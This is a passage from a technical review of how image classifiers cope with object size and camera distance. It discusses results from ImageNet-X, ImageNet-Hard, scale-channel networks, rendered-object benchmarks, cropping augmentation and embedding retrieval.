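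| Larger, wheeled vehicles | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Partial view, dogs | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Partial view, devices | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

These rows are extremes because the published breakdown lists only the four highest and four lowest factors for each group. The figures for "larger" are especially unreliable. If the 151 images were spread evenly over the 17 groups, each group would have about nine, so one or two mistakes would change the ratio a lot. For furniture and food, the ratio for "larger" was zero in all four networks. The low ratios for partly visible dogs make sense if most of those photographs show the face.

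Some of the apparent mistakes are errors in the labels. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with a later, corrected set and found that the original labels were wrong most often on the same factors where the best networks did poorly. A photograph of a small object has room for other objects, and a network that labels the image as one of those may be giving a reasonable answer.

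### Stronger cropping and caption training

Across the series of ResNet-50 networks, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues lowered the minimum crop area in random resized crop from the whole photograph to the usual 8%, which enlarged the training images more. The error ratio for partial views fell and the ratio for small objects rose. This is expected, because random resized crop produces enlarged, cut-off objects and no distant ones.

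However, the ratio can rise without the networks getting worse at small objects. If overall mistakes fall by an eighth while mistakes on small objects stay the same, the ratio goes from 1.4 to 1.6. Geometry also does not explain some side effects. For instance, random colour changes in training lowered the ratio for "larger".

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of training. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) compared versions of a transformer and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt, trained on ImageNet labels with versions trained as CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with captions. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class description whose embedding is most similar to the image's. "Smaller" was one of six factors with high error ratios in all four models. Across several network sizes, the overall ImageNet-X error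 ratio was 1.43 to 1.50 for the label-trained networks and 1.19 to 1.33 for CLIP. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's more varied training data.

But the CLIP networks made more mistakes overall. The base-sized CLIP transformer got 33% of ImageNet wrong, so its ratio of 1.19 corresponds to about 39% wrong on the marked images (if the overall ratio is an average over factors, as seems likely). The label-trained transformer got 14.5% wrong, and its ratio of 1.45 corresponds to about 21%. The highest possible ratio, reached when a network gets every image with the factor wrong, is also lower for this CLIP network (3.0) than for the label-trained one (6.9). CLIP's mistakes are spread more evenly over the factors, but this is no evidence that it recognises small objects more often.

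### What 324 framings of one photograph can show

Another way to study framing is to change it in existing photographs. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, resized each test photograph so that its shorter side was one of 36 lengths between 10 and 1,024 pixels. They divided each resized photograph into a three-by-three grid and cut out a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, filling any missing area with black. This gave 36 × 9 = 324 versions of every photograph. They counted a photograph as correctly classified if the network got at least one version right.

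| Network | Standard framing | Any of 36 chosen versions | Any of 324 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.16% | 85.19% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 94.46% | 96.78% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 95.05% | 97.19% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 94.19% | 96.78% |

Taesiri and colleagues suggest that much of the progress since AlexNet may have come from networks getting better at picking out the right region, and less from better features. The rule behind these numbers is very generous, though, because a user would need to know the label to tell which of the 324 answers to believe.

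Random guessing does fairly well under this rule. Guessing 324 different labels out of 1,000 includes the right one 32.4% of the time, which is the random baseline that Taesiri and colleagues give. If repeats were allowed, it would be about 28%. ResNet-50's 96.78% is far above that, but a network's mistakes are not random guesses. It may give two breeds of terrier nearly equal scores, and then almost any change to the image can switch its answer to the right one. Azulay and Weiss changed many answers with a one-pixel shift, which does not improve the framing.

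Taesiri and colleagues meant the 36-version test to address this objection, because random guessing would succeed only 3.6% of the time. ResNet-50 still reached 94.46%. However, they chose the 36 versions using the same photographs and labels, repeatedly adding whichever version fixed the most remaining mistakes. The test also still counts a photograph as correct if the classifier gets just one of its 36 versions right.

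The paper's breakdown suggests a better control. With the shorter side fixed at 224 pixels and only the position of the square varied, ResNet-50 classified 86.39% of photographs correctly in at least one of up to nine versions. Half of the total gain therefore came without any change in zoom.

A method that has to work without the labels gains much less than the 21 percentage points under the any-of-324 rule. MEMO, an earlier technique, makes 16 altered copies of a test image, adjusts the network so that its average prediction over the copies becomes more confident, and then classifies the original. With random zoomed-in crops as the copies, MEMO raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 77.50%, a gain of 1.4 points. With other alterations, such as rotations and colour changes, accuracy reached 77.27%, so most of the gain did not depend on zoom.

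### Zooming in, zooming out and the need for background

Enlarging helped more often than shrinking. ResNet-50 classified 7.59% of ImageNet photographs correctly only in enlarged versions and 0.40% only in shrunken ones. Enlarging had an advantage in this comparison, since 26 of the 36 lengths enlarged the photograph beyond 224 pixels and only 9 shrank it below that. Some shrunken versions also had little chance of being classified correctly, such as a photograph 10 pixels high in a black square. But the number of attempts alone can't easily explain a nineteenfold difference. Shrinking was more useful for sketches, 2.23% of which were classified correctly only in shrunken versions, perhaps because a drawing has little texture to magnify and its outline matters more.

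Taesiri and colleagues also ran a test that allows only one attempt per photograph. They enlarged or shrank each image by a fixed amount, took the centre, and measured ordinary accuracy on two difficult test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues had built ImageNet-A from photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Networks trained on ImageNet were more accurate as the enlargement increased. CLIP was most accurate at the standard scale and got worse when images were enlarged or shrunk.

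Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP may already pick out the relevant region by itself, or that it may need some background to recognise an object. Training could also explain the result, since random resized crop exposes ImageNet networks to enlarged objects, while encoders trained on captions are given mostly whole images. The test cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that the same zoom can help one classifier and harm another.

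Taesiri and colleagues built a test set, also called ImageNet-Hard, from images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 zoomed versions. They took the images from several existing test sets and removed many with doubtful labels, which left 10,980. They estimate that 14.7% of the remaining labels are wrong. In 2023, the best network they tried, which took 800-pixel inputs, got 39.0% right, compared with 88.4% on ordinary ImageNet. Networks with larger inputs tended to do better. Enlarging the images with a generator that invents plausible detail, then shrinking them again to fit each network, slightly lowered accuracy.

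### Centred objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

The gains from enlarging the centre depend on where the objects are. For each of the nine positions, Taesiri and colleagues measured the share of photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly at one or more scales. The share was higher at the centre than at the worst position by about 25 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet, but by 1 to 5 points on the other test sets. They suggest that the difference on ObjectNet comes from the tall, narrow shape of smartphone pictures.

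Enlarging the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%. Much of that increase could come from the way Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs. They ran ResNet-50 on ten standard crops of each candidate and discarded the photograph if the model classified any crop correctly. Accuracy at the standard framing therefore had to be close to zero, and the model was likely to classify a few images correctly with any new framing. But enlarging the centre also raised the accuracy of ViT-B/32, which they did not use in the selection, from 9.64% to 24.69%. This suggests that many of the photographs probably do contain a centred object that is too small, or too surrounded by other things, for the models to recognise at the standard scale.

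A higher score on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet can thus come from classifying small, centred objects better, though researchers usually interpret it as progress on strange appearances or unusual poses. Neither set shows how common small objects are in ordinary photographs. For ImageNet-A's dragonfly class, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues kept 80 of the 81,413 photographs they started with.

### What else changes when an object is small

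Photographs of small objects are often hard to classify for other reasons too. The example form that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues published shows a photograph of a cow in the water at a beach. The annotator marked the cow as small, but also as partly out of the frame, partly hidden by another object, and different from the prototypes in pose, background and colour. If a network gets this photograph wrong, size is one of several possible causes. The untypical dogs that Azulay and Weiss describe are likewise far from the camera and share the picture with several other objects.

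Clutter alone could produce the error ratios in ImageNet-X. Suppose a network gets 80% of uncluttered photographs right and 50% of cluttered ones, regardless of object size. If 60% of small-object photographs are cluttered and 10% of the others are, its accuracy is 62% on small objects and 77% on the others. If small objects appear in 5% of all photographs, the overall error rate is 23.75%, and the error ratio for "smaller" is 0.38/0.2375 = 1.6.

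The mix of classes also changes with object size. Annotators ticked "smaller" less often for dogs than for other classes, so an average over small-object images gives dogs less weight. Blur can vary with size too, because photographers choose lens and focus to suit the subject.

Reframing a single photograph keeps the subject, light and viewpoint the same, but it changes more than the subject's size. Cropping also removes surroundings that might have caused the network to misclassify the subject, and shrinking adds a black border.

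## Training experiments with some sizes left out or simulated

Researchers can separate the effect of size from those of clutter, pose and blur by training a network on objects at a few sizes, then testing it on the same kinds of object at other sizes. Most of these experiments produce the other sizes by resizing pictures, but one moved a virtual camera in a 3D renderer.

### Digits at a single size

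In *Exploring the ability of CNNs to generalise to previously unseen scales*, Jansson and Lindeberg (2020) trained networks on handwritten digits of one size and tested them on digits of many other sizes. The figures below come from their 2021 paper, which extends these experiments.

MNIST Large Scale is a dataset made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in pictures 28 pixels wide. Each picture was resized by a factor between 1/2 and 8, then padded with black or cropped to a width of 112 pixels. At a factor of 4, the picture exactly fills this frame. The digits usually stay whole up to a factor of about 5.7 and lose their edges beyond that.

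The ordinary network in the comparison had eight convolutional layers. Jansson and Lindeberg trained it on 50,000 digits of a single size (1, 2 or 4), then tested it on 10,000 other digits at sizes from 1/2 to 8. Accuracy dropped steeply once the test digits differed from the training size by more than a factor of about 1.4. The table lists their average accuracies by the gap between training and test sizes; guessing would get 10% right.

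| Test digits compared with training digits | Training size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large to equal | 1 | 88.26% |
| Equal to twice as large | 4 | 82.59% |
| 2 to 4 times smaller | 2 | 27.87% |
| 2 to 4 times larger | 2 | 26.08% |
| 4 to 8 times smaller | 4 | 11.45% |
| 4 to 8 times larger | 1 | 11.85% |

The network did about equally badly on digits that were too small and digits that were too large, and beyond a factor of four it was close to guessing. The frame cuts off some of the largest digits, but this explains little of the drop in accuracy, since networks built to handle changes in scale got over 90% of the same digits right.

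Jansson and Lindeberg also trained the network on digits resized at random to sizes between 1 and 4, the simplest form of zoom augmentation. Its accuracy within that range was 99.09%, compared with 50.78% to 79.88% for the networks trained at one size. Between sizes 1/2 and 1 it was 88.23%, almost the same as for the network trained only at size 1. Between sizes 4 and 8 it was 73.98%, lower than the 82.59% of the network trained only at size 4, perhaps because few of the random sizes were close to 4. Training on narrower ranges, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 4, did not help outside those ranges either.

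So the network learned each size it was shown but no general rule about size. If the same holds for photographs, random resized crop should do little to help classifiers recognize distant objects, because it only enlarges objects. The results of Touvron and colleagues also suggest this.

Digits are close to a best case for zoom augmentation. They are flat black-and-white shapes with no perspective, focus or scenery to change with distance, so a shrunken digit looks almost exactly like one photographed from further away. Resizing a photograph of a dog imitates a change in distance less accurately.

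### Scale-channel networks

Jansson and Lindeberg wanted a network that recognises new sizes after training on only one. Their best designs, called foveated scale-channel networks, process a picture in four steps:

1. The software makes copies of the picture at a series of sizes. The main experiments used 17 copies, each about 1.19 times the size of the one before.
2. It takes a region of the same number of pixels from the centre of each copy. In an enlarged copy this region covers only the middle of the original picture, and in a shrunken copy it covers much more of it with less detail.
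3. One small convolutional network, with the same weights every time, gives each region a score for every digit.
4. For each digit, the software keeps the highest score over all the copies (the FovMax network) or the average score (FovAvg).

Each copy, together with the network that processes it, is a scale channel. Suppose the small network was trained on digits of size 1 and receives a digit of size 4. The channel that shrinks the picture fourfold reduces the digit to size 1, the size used in training.

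In symbols, let f be the picture, f_s the picture resized by a factor s, and φ the small network. The output of FovMax is

Λ(f) = max over s of φ(f_s).

If the whole picture is first enlarged by a factor t, the channel for s receives f_st instead of f_s, so each channel's old input goes to another channel. With an infinite series of sizes, the set of inputs stays the same, and so does the highest score. A real network has a finite series, so an object near either end can fall outside it. The match is also exact only when t is a whole number of steps in the series.

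The table shows accuracy after training at size 1 only. FovConc and SWMax are older types of scale-channel network that Jansson and Lindeberg rebuilt for comparison.

| Network | Sizes 1/2 to 1 | Sizes 1 to 4 | Sizes 4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 88.26% | 50.78% | 11.85% |
| FovConc | 80.76% | 48.64% | 4.61% |
| SWMax | 95.06% | 97.60% | 69.52% |
| FovAvg | 99.15% | 99.27% | 90.82% |
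| FovMax | 99.15% | 99.35% | 93.70% |

FovConc also resizes the picture and shares weights between channels, yet it did no better than the ordinary network. It feeds all the scores into a final layer with its own weights instead of taking their maximum or average. Training at one size doesn't teach that layer useful weights for channels it doesn't need at that size, so it fails when a new size requires those channels. When trained on digits of sizes 1 to 4, FovConc with 17 channels reached 99.33% accuracy within that range. A network built to handle many sizes can therefore still need training examples at each of them.

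SWMax slides its small network across each entire enlarged copy of the image, so some of the network's inputs are digit fragments, which were not in the training set. Jansson and Lindeberg think the network sometimes gives a fragment a high score for the wrong digit.

FovMax and FovAvg recognise objects over a range of sizes that follows the range their channels cover. Reducing the step between channels from a factor of 2 to 1.4 improved accuracy noticeably, but a further reduction to 1.19 made little difference. The channel that contributed most to the answer shifted in proportion to the digit's size, as expected from the design. Adding more sizes to the training set changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points for sizes from 1 to 4.

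Scale-channel networks digitally zoom the test image. Taesiri and colleagues similarly made 324 versions of each photograph, but they needed the label to choose among them, whereas a scale-channel network uses scores to choose. It has to run the small network once per channel, and it looks for the object in the middle of the picture unless someone adds a search over positions.

### From digits to small photographs

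Jansson and Lindeberg repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck". They trained on the original photographs and tested on copies resized by factors from 1/2 to 2. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to about 40% at half size and 30% at double size. FovMax and FovAvg stayed above 70% at half size but fell to about 50% at double size.

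That is a large improvement, but the results still vary with size much more than they did on digits. At half size, a photograph is 16 pixels wide and has lost detail that no channel can restore. At double size, only the middle of the photograph fits in the 32-pixel frame. Jansson and Lindeberg chose these conditions to test whether the method would still help where its assumptions fail.

Instead of resizing the picture, one can resize the filters. Jansson and Lindeberg show that the two are mathematically equivalent, apart from a change of coordinates. Lindeberg built a network on resized filters in *Scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (2020) and tested it on MNIST Large Scale. Each filter first blurs the picture with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped average of width σ. It then measures how quickly the brightness of the blurred picture L changes in each direction, and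 how quickly that change itself changes:

J = C₀ + σ(C_x L_x + C_y L_y) + ½σ²(C_xx L_xx + 2C_xy L_xy + C_yy L_yy)

The subscripts on L stand for derivatives. L_x is the slope from left to right, and L_xx is the rate at which that slope changes. Training adjusts only the constants C. Doubling a picture's size spreads an edge over twice as many pixels, which halves its slope. Doubling σ widens the filter to match, and the factor σ in front of the slope makes up for the halving, so the response stays the same without new weights. The full network runs several channels with the same constants and different values of σ, then pools their scores as a scale-channel network does.

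*Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks* (Perzanowski and Lindeberg, 2024) applied this design to CIFAR-10 and to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The networks were trained on images at the original size and tested at sizes from half to double that. Randomly switching off channels during training improved accuracy at both the training size and the new sizes.

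The networks in these experiments were still fairly shallow. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, added skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and make deep networks easier to train. With 18 layers, the new design classified 92.2% to 92.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at the training size, about 7 percentage points more than the 2024 design. The gap widened to up to 12 points on enlarged photographs and 8.5 on shrunken ones, so the new design's accuracy depended less on size. On the clothing images, it reached 94.3% at the training size and stayed nearly level across the whole range, falling slightly at the smallest sizes. Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute this fall to lost detail and the coarse pixel grid.

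Their CIFAR-10 results are not directly comparable with those from 2021 because they used a 64-pixel frame, which fits a photograph at double size, and filled the space around smaller copies with a mirror image of the photograph. Part of the improvement at double size may come from the larger frame.

They also tested on traffic signs and objects in aerial images, which another group had cut out of larger photographs and shrunk to between 17 and 64 pixels. The cut-outs include some of the original background. Networks trained on only the small, medium or large third of this range did slightly better than the 2024 design at the sizes they had trained on, and clearly better at the other sizes. These sets have only 25 training objects per class.

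The most demanding photographs in this line of work come from STL-10, which has ten classes of 96-pixel images. Without the extra channels, the new design classified 89.36% of the ordinary test set correctly with 2.1 million weights. The best network in the comparison reached 91.49% with 11 million. Perzanowski and Lindeberg also report strong scale generalisation on a version of the set resized by factors from one half to two. Before resizing, they removed about 10% of the photographs, including most of those that were blurry or poorly lit, or whose object was far off-centre or largely hidden. Many photographs of distant objects have some of these faults.

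Built-in scale handling works on small photographs when object size varies by a factor of four. That range is narrow compared with real scenes, where a dog's size in the image changes by a factor of 200 between 0.25 m and 50 m from the camera. Memory is one obstacle to larger tests. On STL-10, the six-channel network used so much memory that a single graphics processor could hold only 17 images at a time. Rahman and colleagues instead added a correcting module to pre-trained transformers, which avoids training a special network from scratch.

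### Moving the camera in a renderer

In all these experiments the camera stayed in place. *A New Benchmark* (Tang and Jia, 2023) varied the camera's distance by rendering 3D models of objects from ten classes. The software placed a virtual camera at a random distance between 0.8 and 2.4 units from the object. It also chose a random viewing direction, surface texture and light, then pasted the object onto a random background photograph.

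They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on 120,000 of these images and tested it on 60,000 more from the same process (the matched test in the table below). They then held the distance constant in the training images, without changing the number of training images or the test set.

| Camera distance in training | Accuracy on matched test | Accuracy without backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 0.8 to 2.4 | 87.63% | 78.55% |
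| 1 | 68.77% | 58.00% |
| 1.5 | 80.80% | 72.22% |
| 2 | 77.61% | 70.10% |
| Mix of 1, 1.5 and 2 | 87.12% | 77.55% |

Tang and Jia write that accuracy dropped by 18.86%, meaning percentage points, from 87.63% to 68.77%. The relative fall is 21.5%. This was the worst of the three cases. Fixing the distance at 1.5 lowered accuracy by 6.83 points, and fixing it at 2 lowered it by 10.02 points. The mix of three distances came within 0.51 points of the full range.

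The pinhole relation, by which an object at distance 2 spans half as many pixels as at distance 1, helps explain the order of the accuracies. If the test distances are spread evenly, about 38% of the test images show the object within a factor of 1.4 of its size at distance 1, compared with 66% for distance 1.5 and 62% for distance 2. This puts the three distances in the same order as their accuracies. With the mix, every test image is within a factor of 1.25 of a training distance. ResNet-50 on rendered objects therefore seems to tolerate roughly the same change in size as the small network did on digits.

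Distance mattered less than some other factors. Fixing the camera in one viewing direction cut accuracy to between 25% and 34%, and using a single texture cut it to between 50% and 80%. Fixing the position of the light lowered it by only about one percentage point.

This is good evidence that coverage of distances affects accuracy, because the training sets differed in nothing else. It is weaker evidence about outdoor photographs, because the random backgrounds did not change with distance, so a distant object had no more scenery around it than a near one. The farthest distance was also only three times the nearest, and each accuracy figure comes from a single training run.

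Tang and Jia also did not report how the networks trained at a fixed distance did on real photographs. Even the network trained at all distances classified only 23.35% of real photographs of the same ten classes correctly, so its other faults would probably have hidden much of the effect of distance.

They trained the networks in the table without augmentation, so the experiment does not show whether random zoom could have made up for the missing distances. In a separate, related comparison, they trained ResNet-50 on a constant supply of new renders at all distances, and it reached 98.19% on the matched test and 25.04% on real photographs. Strong augmentation, including random resized crop and colour changes, lowered the matched-test score to 96.26% and raised the photograph score to 42.82%. Training already covered every distance in the matched test, so the crop could not have supplied missing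 ones there. The gain on real photographs may come as much from the colour changes as from the crop.

### Separating size from position in the random crop

Random resized crop changes an object's size and position together. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet with each change alone and tested it on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

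| Training images | What varies | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central crop of fixed size | Nothing | 63.49% | |
| Central crop of random size | Size | 67.84% | 4.35 points |
| Fixed-size crop at a random place | Position, slightly | 67.93% | 4.44 points |
| Random shift of up to 30% | Position | 69.14% | 5.65 points |
| Random shift, then central crop of random size | Both | 69.30% | 5.81 points |
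| Random resized crop | Both | 70.05% | 6.56 points |

Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from varying position. A random shift alone achieved 86% of the gain, and adding random sizes brought only another 0.16 points. The fixed-size crop did worse than the shift, probably because a 224-pixel crop can move at most 16 pixels from the centre along the photograph's shorter side, which is 256 pixels long.

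Varying size alone still produced two-thirds of the gain. The gains from the two kinds of change overlap, perhaps because either one makes it harder for a network to memorise the training photographs. Objects also appear at much the same sizes in the test photographs as in the training photographs, so handling unusual sizes does little to improve the score on this test. The two kinds of change could contribute different shares of the gain on a test of distant objects.

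They then changed how often the software chose small crops, while keeping the usual range of 8% to 100% of the photograph. Accuracy stayed near 70% when the average crop covered between 54% and 69% of the photograph. It fell to 63.74%, hardly better than with no random crop, when the average was only 16%. Very small crops also make training objects much larger than test objects, which is the mismatch that Touvron and colleagues had calculated.

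Bouchacourt and colleagues also measured how much an embedding moves when a photograph changes. Let d be the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of a photograph and its altered copy. Let b be the same distance for two unrelated photographs. Their score is

invariance = (b − d) / b.

A score of 1 means the embedding did not move, and a score of 0 means it moved as far away as the embedding of an unrelated photograph. For zooming in, training left the average score unchanged, and standard augmentation barely raised it. This can be consistent with the finding that random resized crop helps networks classify enlarged objects, because an embedding can move considerably without crossing into another class. The crop may teach a network to give the same label at several sizes while leaving the embeddings different, which would matter for a search system that compares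 embeddings directly.

### Classes that lose from strong cropping

A crop can remove the object the label names, and this harms some classes more than others. A patch of zebra skin is enough to identify a zebra, but a patch of plain cloth could come from a shirt, a coat or a dress.

In 2022, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed that strong augmentation can lower accuracy disproportionately on some ImageNet classes. Average accuracy can hide such losses. If 950 classes each gain one point and 50 each lose ten, the average still rises by 0.45 points.

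*A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation* (2024) repeats the experiment with ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). As random cropping, combined with random mirroring, got stronger, average accuracy rose until some classes dropped sharply and pulled it down. The average then fell faster than it had on ImageNet. One explanation in the paper is that cropping to the same percentage leaves far fewer pixels in a small image. Half of a 32×32 image is 512 pixels, while half of a 224×224 image is about 25,000.

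Some of the measured harm could come from the labels used in testing. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a finding that nearly 20% of ImageNet's validation images contain objects from several classes. If a photograph labelled "keyboard" also shows a monitor, training crops will sometimes show only the monitor under the label "keyboard". On a similar test photograph, the answer "monitor" counts as a mistake even though it is correct. The paper therefore analyses the drops in accuracy with a newer set of labels that allows several correct answers per image, and examines which classes the networks confuse.

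The same paper cites earlier work in which a smaller minimum crop made networks rely more on texture, plausibly because a small crop shows fur or fabric but cuts off the outline. This reliance could make distant objects harder to recognize, since their texture disappears before their outline does. But Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that stronger cropping lowered the relative error on ImageNet photographs with unusual textures, backgrounds or patterns. An unusual texture in an otherwise clear photograph is a different problem from a missing texture, so neither result establishes how strong cropping affects the recognition of distant objects.

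Using a different crop strength for each class might protect the classes that cropping hurts most, but the amount of zoom would then predict the label, and the classifier could learn to use it as a shortcut.

### Real distances, resized pictures and built-in scale handling

The table marks which experiments changed the distance between camera and object.

| Experiment | How the sizes were made | Real change of distance? |
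|---|---|---|
| Jansson and Lindeberg, digits and CIFAR-10 | Resized pictures | No |
| Perzanowski and Lindeberg, clothing, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | Resized pictures | No |
| Perzanowski and Lindeberg, signs and aerial images | Shrunken cut-outs with some background | No |
| Tang and Jia, rendered objects | Virtual camera moved | Yes for the object, no for the background |
| Bouchacourt and colleagues, ImageNet | Crops | No |
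| *A data-centric approach*, small images | Crops | No |

Collecting images at more distances has the most direct support, and a few well-spaced distances may be enough. In Tang and Jia, neighbouring distances differed by a factor of at most 1.5. At that spacing, 13 distances would cover 0.25 m to 50 m. This assumes that a network handles a change from 30 m to 45 m as easily as one from 1 m to 1.5 m, which is doubtful once the dog spans only a few pixels.

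Resizing existing pictures takes far less work than collecting new ones, and it worked very well for digits, but only at the sizes that the resizing produced. To help with distant objects, resizing has to make the objects smaller. Stronger enlargement does not replace this, and it can reduce accuracy on classes that can't be recognized from a fragment of the object.

Built-in scale handling is the only one of the three that worked at sizes absent from training. It suits cases where examples at other sizes are scarce. When Jansson and Lindeberg reduced the number of training digits, FovAvg kept its accuracy better than any other network, even though the training set covered all the test sizes. But a scale channel can only resize what the camera recorded, so, like zoom augmentation, it can't restore missing detail. The published tests also use small pictures with few classes.

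With Tang and Jia's renderer, one could train on images at distance 1, either adding shrunken copies or using a scale-channel network, and then test at all distances. The result could be compared directly with their measurements of 68.77% for training at one distance and 87.12% for training at three.

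## Accuracy and confidence when only object size changes

Training a network on selected sizes shows what it can learn. To see how an unfamiliar object size affects an existing classifier, researchers test it, without retraining it, on images that differ only in the object's size. Computer-rendered objects suit this well because the software can repeat a view exactly at any distance.

### Rendered and pasted objects, 2018 to 2023

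An early test of this kind found little effect of distance. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet's classes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, on a plain white background, from 12 directions and at distances of 4, 6 and 8 units. Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified 84.2%, 84.4% and 81.1% of the pictures correctly, respectively. Each distance had 360 pictures, so the network made about a dozen more mistakes at 8 units than at either shorter distance.

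The range of sizes was narrow, since an object at a distance of 8 units is still half as wide in the picture as at 4. Alcorn and colleagues also picked the 30 models from about 100, partly because Inception-v3 recognised them with high confidence.

The same network did far worse when depth, position and rotation all varied at random. For the median object, it classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly, and those mostly showed the object close to the camera. The researchers then took random poses that the network had classified correctly and changed one property at a time. A new random depth typically caused a mistake in 81% of cases, compared with 42% for a new horizontal position and 49% for a new vertical one. The smallest change in depth that caused a mistake typically altered the area of the object's bounding box by 5.4%.

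The two results are compatible. Many of the random starting poses were unusual, and the network probably classified them correctly by only a small margin, so a slight change in size could change its answer. A classifier may tolerate a twofold change in size when a bus is seen from a familiar angle, but hardly any when the bus is lying on its roof.

The SI-SCORE image set covers a wider range of sizes. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues made it for *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) by pasting 614 objects cut from photographs into the middle of nature scenes, at sizes from 1% to 100% of the image area. They trained a ResNet-50 and a much larger ResNet on 1.3 million to 13 million images, fine-tuned both on ImageNet, and compared each network's accuracy at every size with its own best accuracy.

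With more training images, accuracy became more even across object sizes, especially in the larger network. The improvement was greatest for objects that cover 10% to 20% of the image. A dog 0.5 m across covers that much at a distance of 1.1 to 1.6 m. The smallest objects in SI-SCORE correspond to the same dog at 5 m, so the test did not include truly distant objects.

Djolonga and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s that rescale activations differently. The one using batch normalisation did better on large objects, while the one using group normalisation did better on small ones. The researchers don't explain why, but the result means that two networks with the same training data can do best at different object sizes.

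*PUG* (2023) made the test images look more like photographs by rendering them with a video game engine. One of its image sets contains objects from 151 ImageNet classes at seven sizes. Averaged over those sizes, the accuracy of eleven networks ranged from 30.5% to 52.9%, compared with 62.9% to 85.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Size was probably not the main reason for these low scores. When the camera circled the object instead, average accuracy was nearly as low, between 31.7% and 56.0%. All eleven networks were less accurate when texture, lighting or background changed than when size changed. Rendered objects seem to be hard for these networks to classify at any size. An average over seven sizes also doesn't show where accuracy begins to fall.

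*PUG* also examines how the embeddings of nine vision-language encoders change when an animal changes size. Subtracting an animal's embedding at the first size from its embedding at the second gives the direction of the change. If an increase in size moved the embeddings of a penguin and a camel in the same direction, the cosine similarity of the two directions would be close to 1. The average was 0.06 for size, compared with 0.78 for a change of background. A developer therefore cannot correct for object size by adding the same vector to every embedding. The low figure might also arise if embeddings barely moved with size, since tiny movements would be mostly noise.

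### Finding the same object at another distance

In 2026, Meivar and colleagues tested whether changing an object's distance moves its embedding enough to matter. They rendered 3,021 objects from 120 categories at distances of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 5 units, from the same direction, with the same lighting and a grey background. Each object appears 3.3 times as wide at the nearest distance as at the farthest.

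The task was retrieval, in which software searches a gallery for another picture of the object in a query picture. It ranks the gallery by the cosine similarity between each picture's embedding and the query's. Recall at 1 is the share of queries for which the top-ranked picture shows the same object. For each query, the gallery held one picture of the same object at a different distance, along with pictures of the 3,020 other objects at all five distances.

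The table gives recall at 1 for five of the twelve encoders, arranged by how much the object's width differs between the query and the matching picture.

| Difference in width | ResNet-50 | Swin-L | CLIP-L | SigLIP 2-L | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.33 times | 95.4% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| 2 times | 14.6% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 51.0% | 45.6% |
| 2.33 times | 9.6% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 44.2% | 45.4% |
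| 2.5 times | 3.7% | 25.3% | 21.8% | 28.8% | 25.0% |
| 3.33 times | 0.6% | 7.3% | 5.9% | 12.6% | 11.0% |

All five were almost perfect when the sizes were similar but failed on most queries once the widths differed by a factor of 2.33. Swin, like two other designs in the study, processes an image at several scales, but its accuracy still fell. CLIP and SigLIP 2, the encoders trained on images and captions, were among the best at the larger differences.

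### Separating lost detail from framing

A distant object has less detail and fills less of the frame. To separate these effects, Meivar and colleagues repeated the search with the tight, enlarged crops described earlier, which differ only in blur. Any mistakes that persist should come from lost detail.

If α is recall at 1 before cropping and β is recall at 1 after it, the share of mistakes due to lost detail is

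detail share = (1 − β) / (1 − α).

For DINOv3-L, α is 0.785 and β is 0.960, so the share is 0.040/0.215, or 19%. Cropping removed the other 81% of the mistakes. (Recall before cropping is higher here than in the search described earlier because the gallery holds only the 3,021 pictures taken at the target distance.)

| Encoder | Recall before cropping | Recall after cropping | Share due to lost detail |
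|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2-L | 77.7% | 98.3% | 8% |
| Swin-L | 84.0% | 98.5% | 9% |
| FlexiViT-L | 75.0% | 97.8% | 9% |
| ConvNeXt V2-H | 75.9% | 97.1% | 12% |
| ConvNeXt V2-B | 74.4% | 96.0% | 16% |
| DINOv2-L | 75.2% | 95.2% | 19% |
| DINOv2-G | 76.9% | 95.6% | 19% |
| DINOv3-L | 78.5% | 96.0% | 19% |
| ResNet-50 | 61.0% | 92.2% | 20% |
| CLIP-L | 81.2% | 92.4% | 40% |
| SigLIP 2-L | 79.8% | 88.7% | 56% |
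| DUSt3R-L | 34.4% | 45.5% | 83% |

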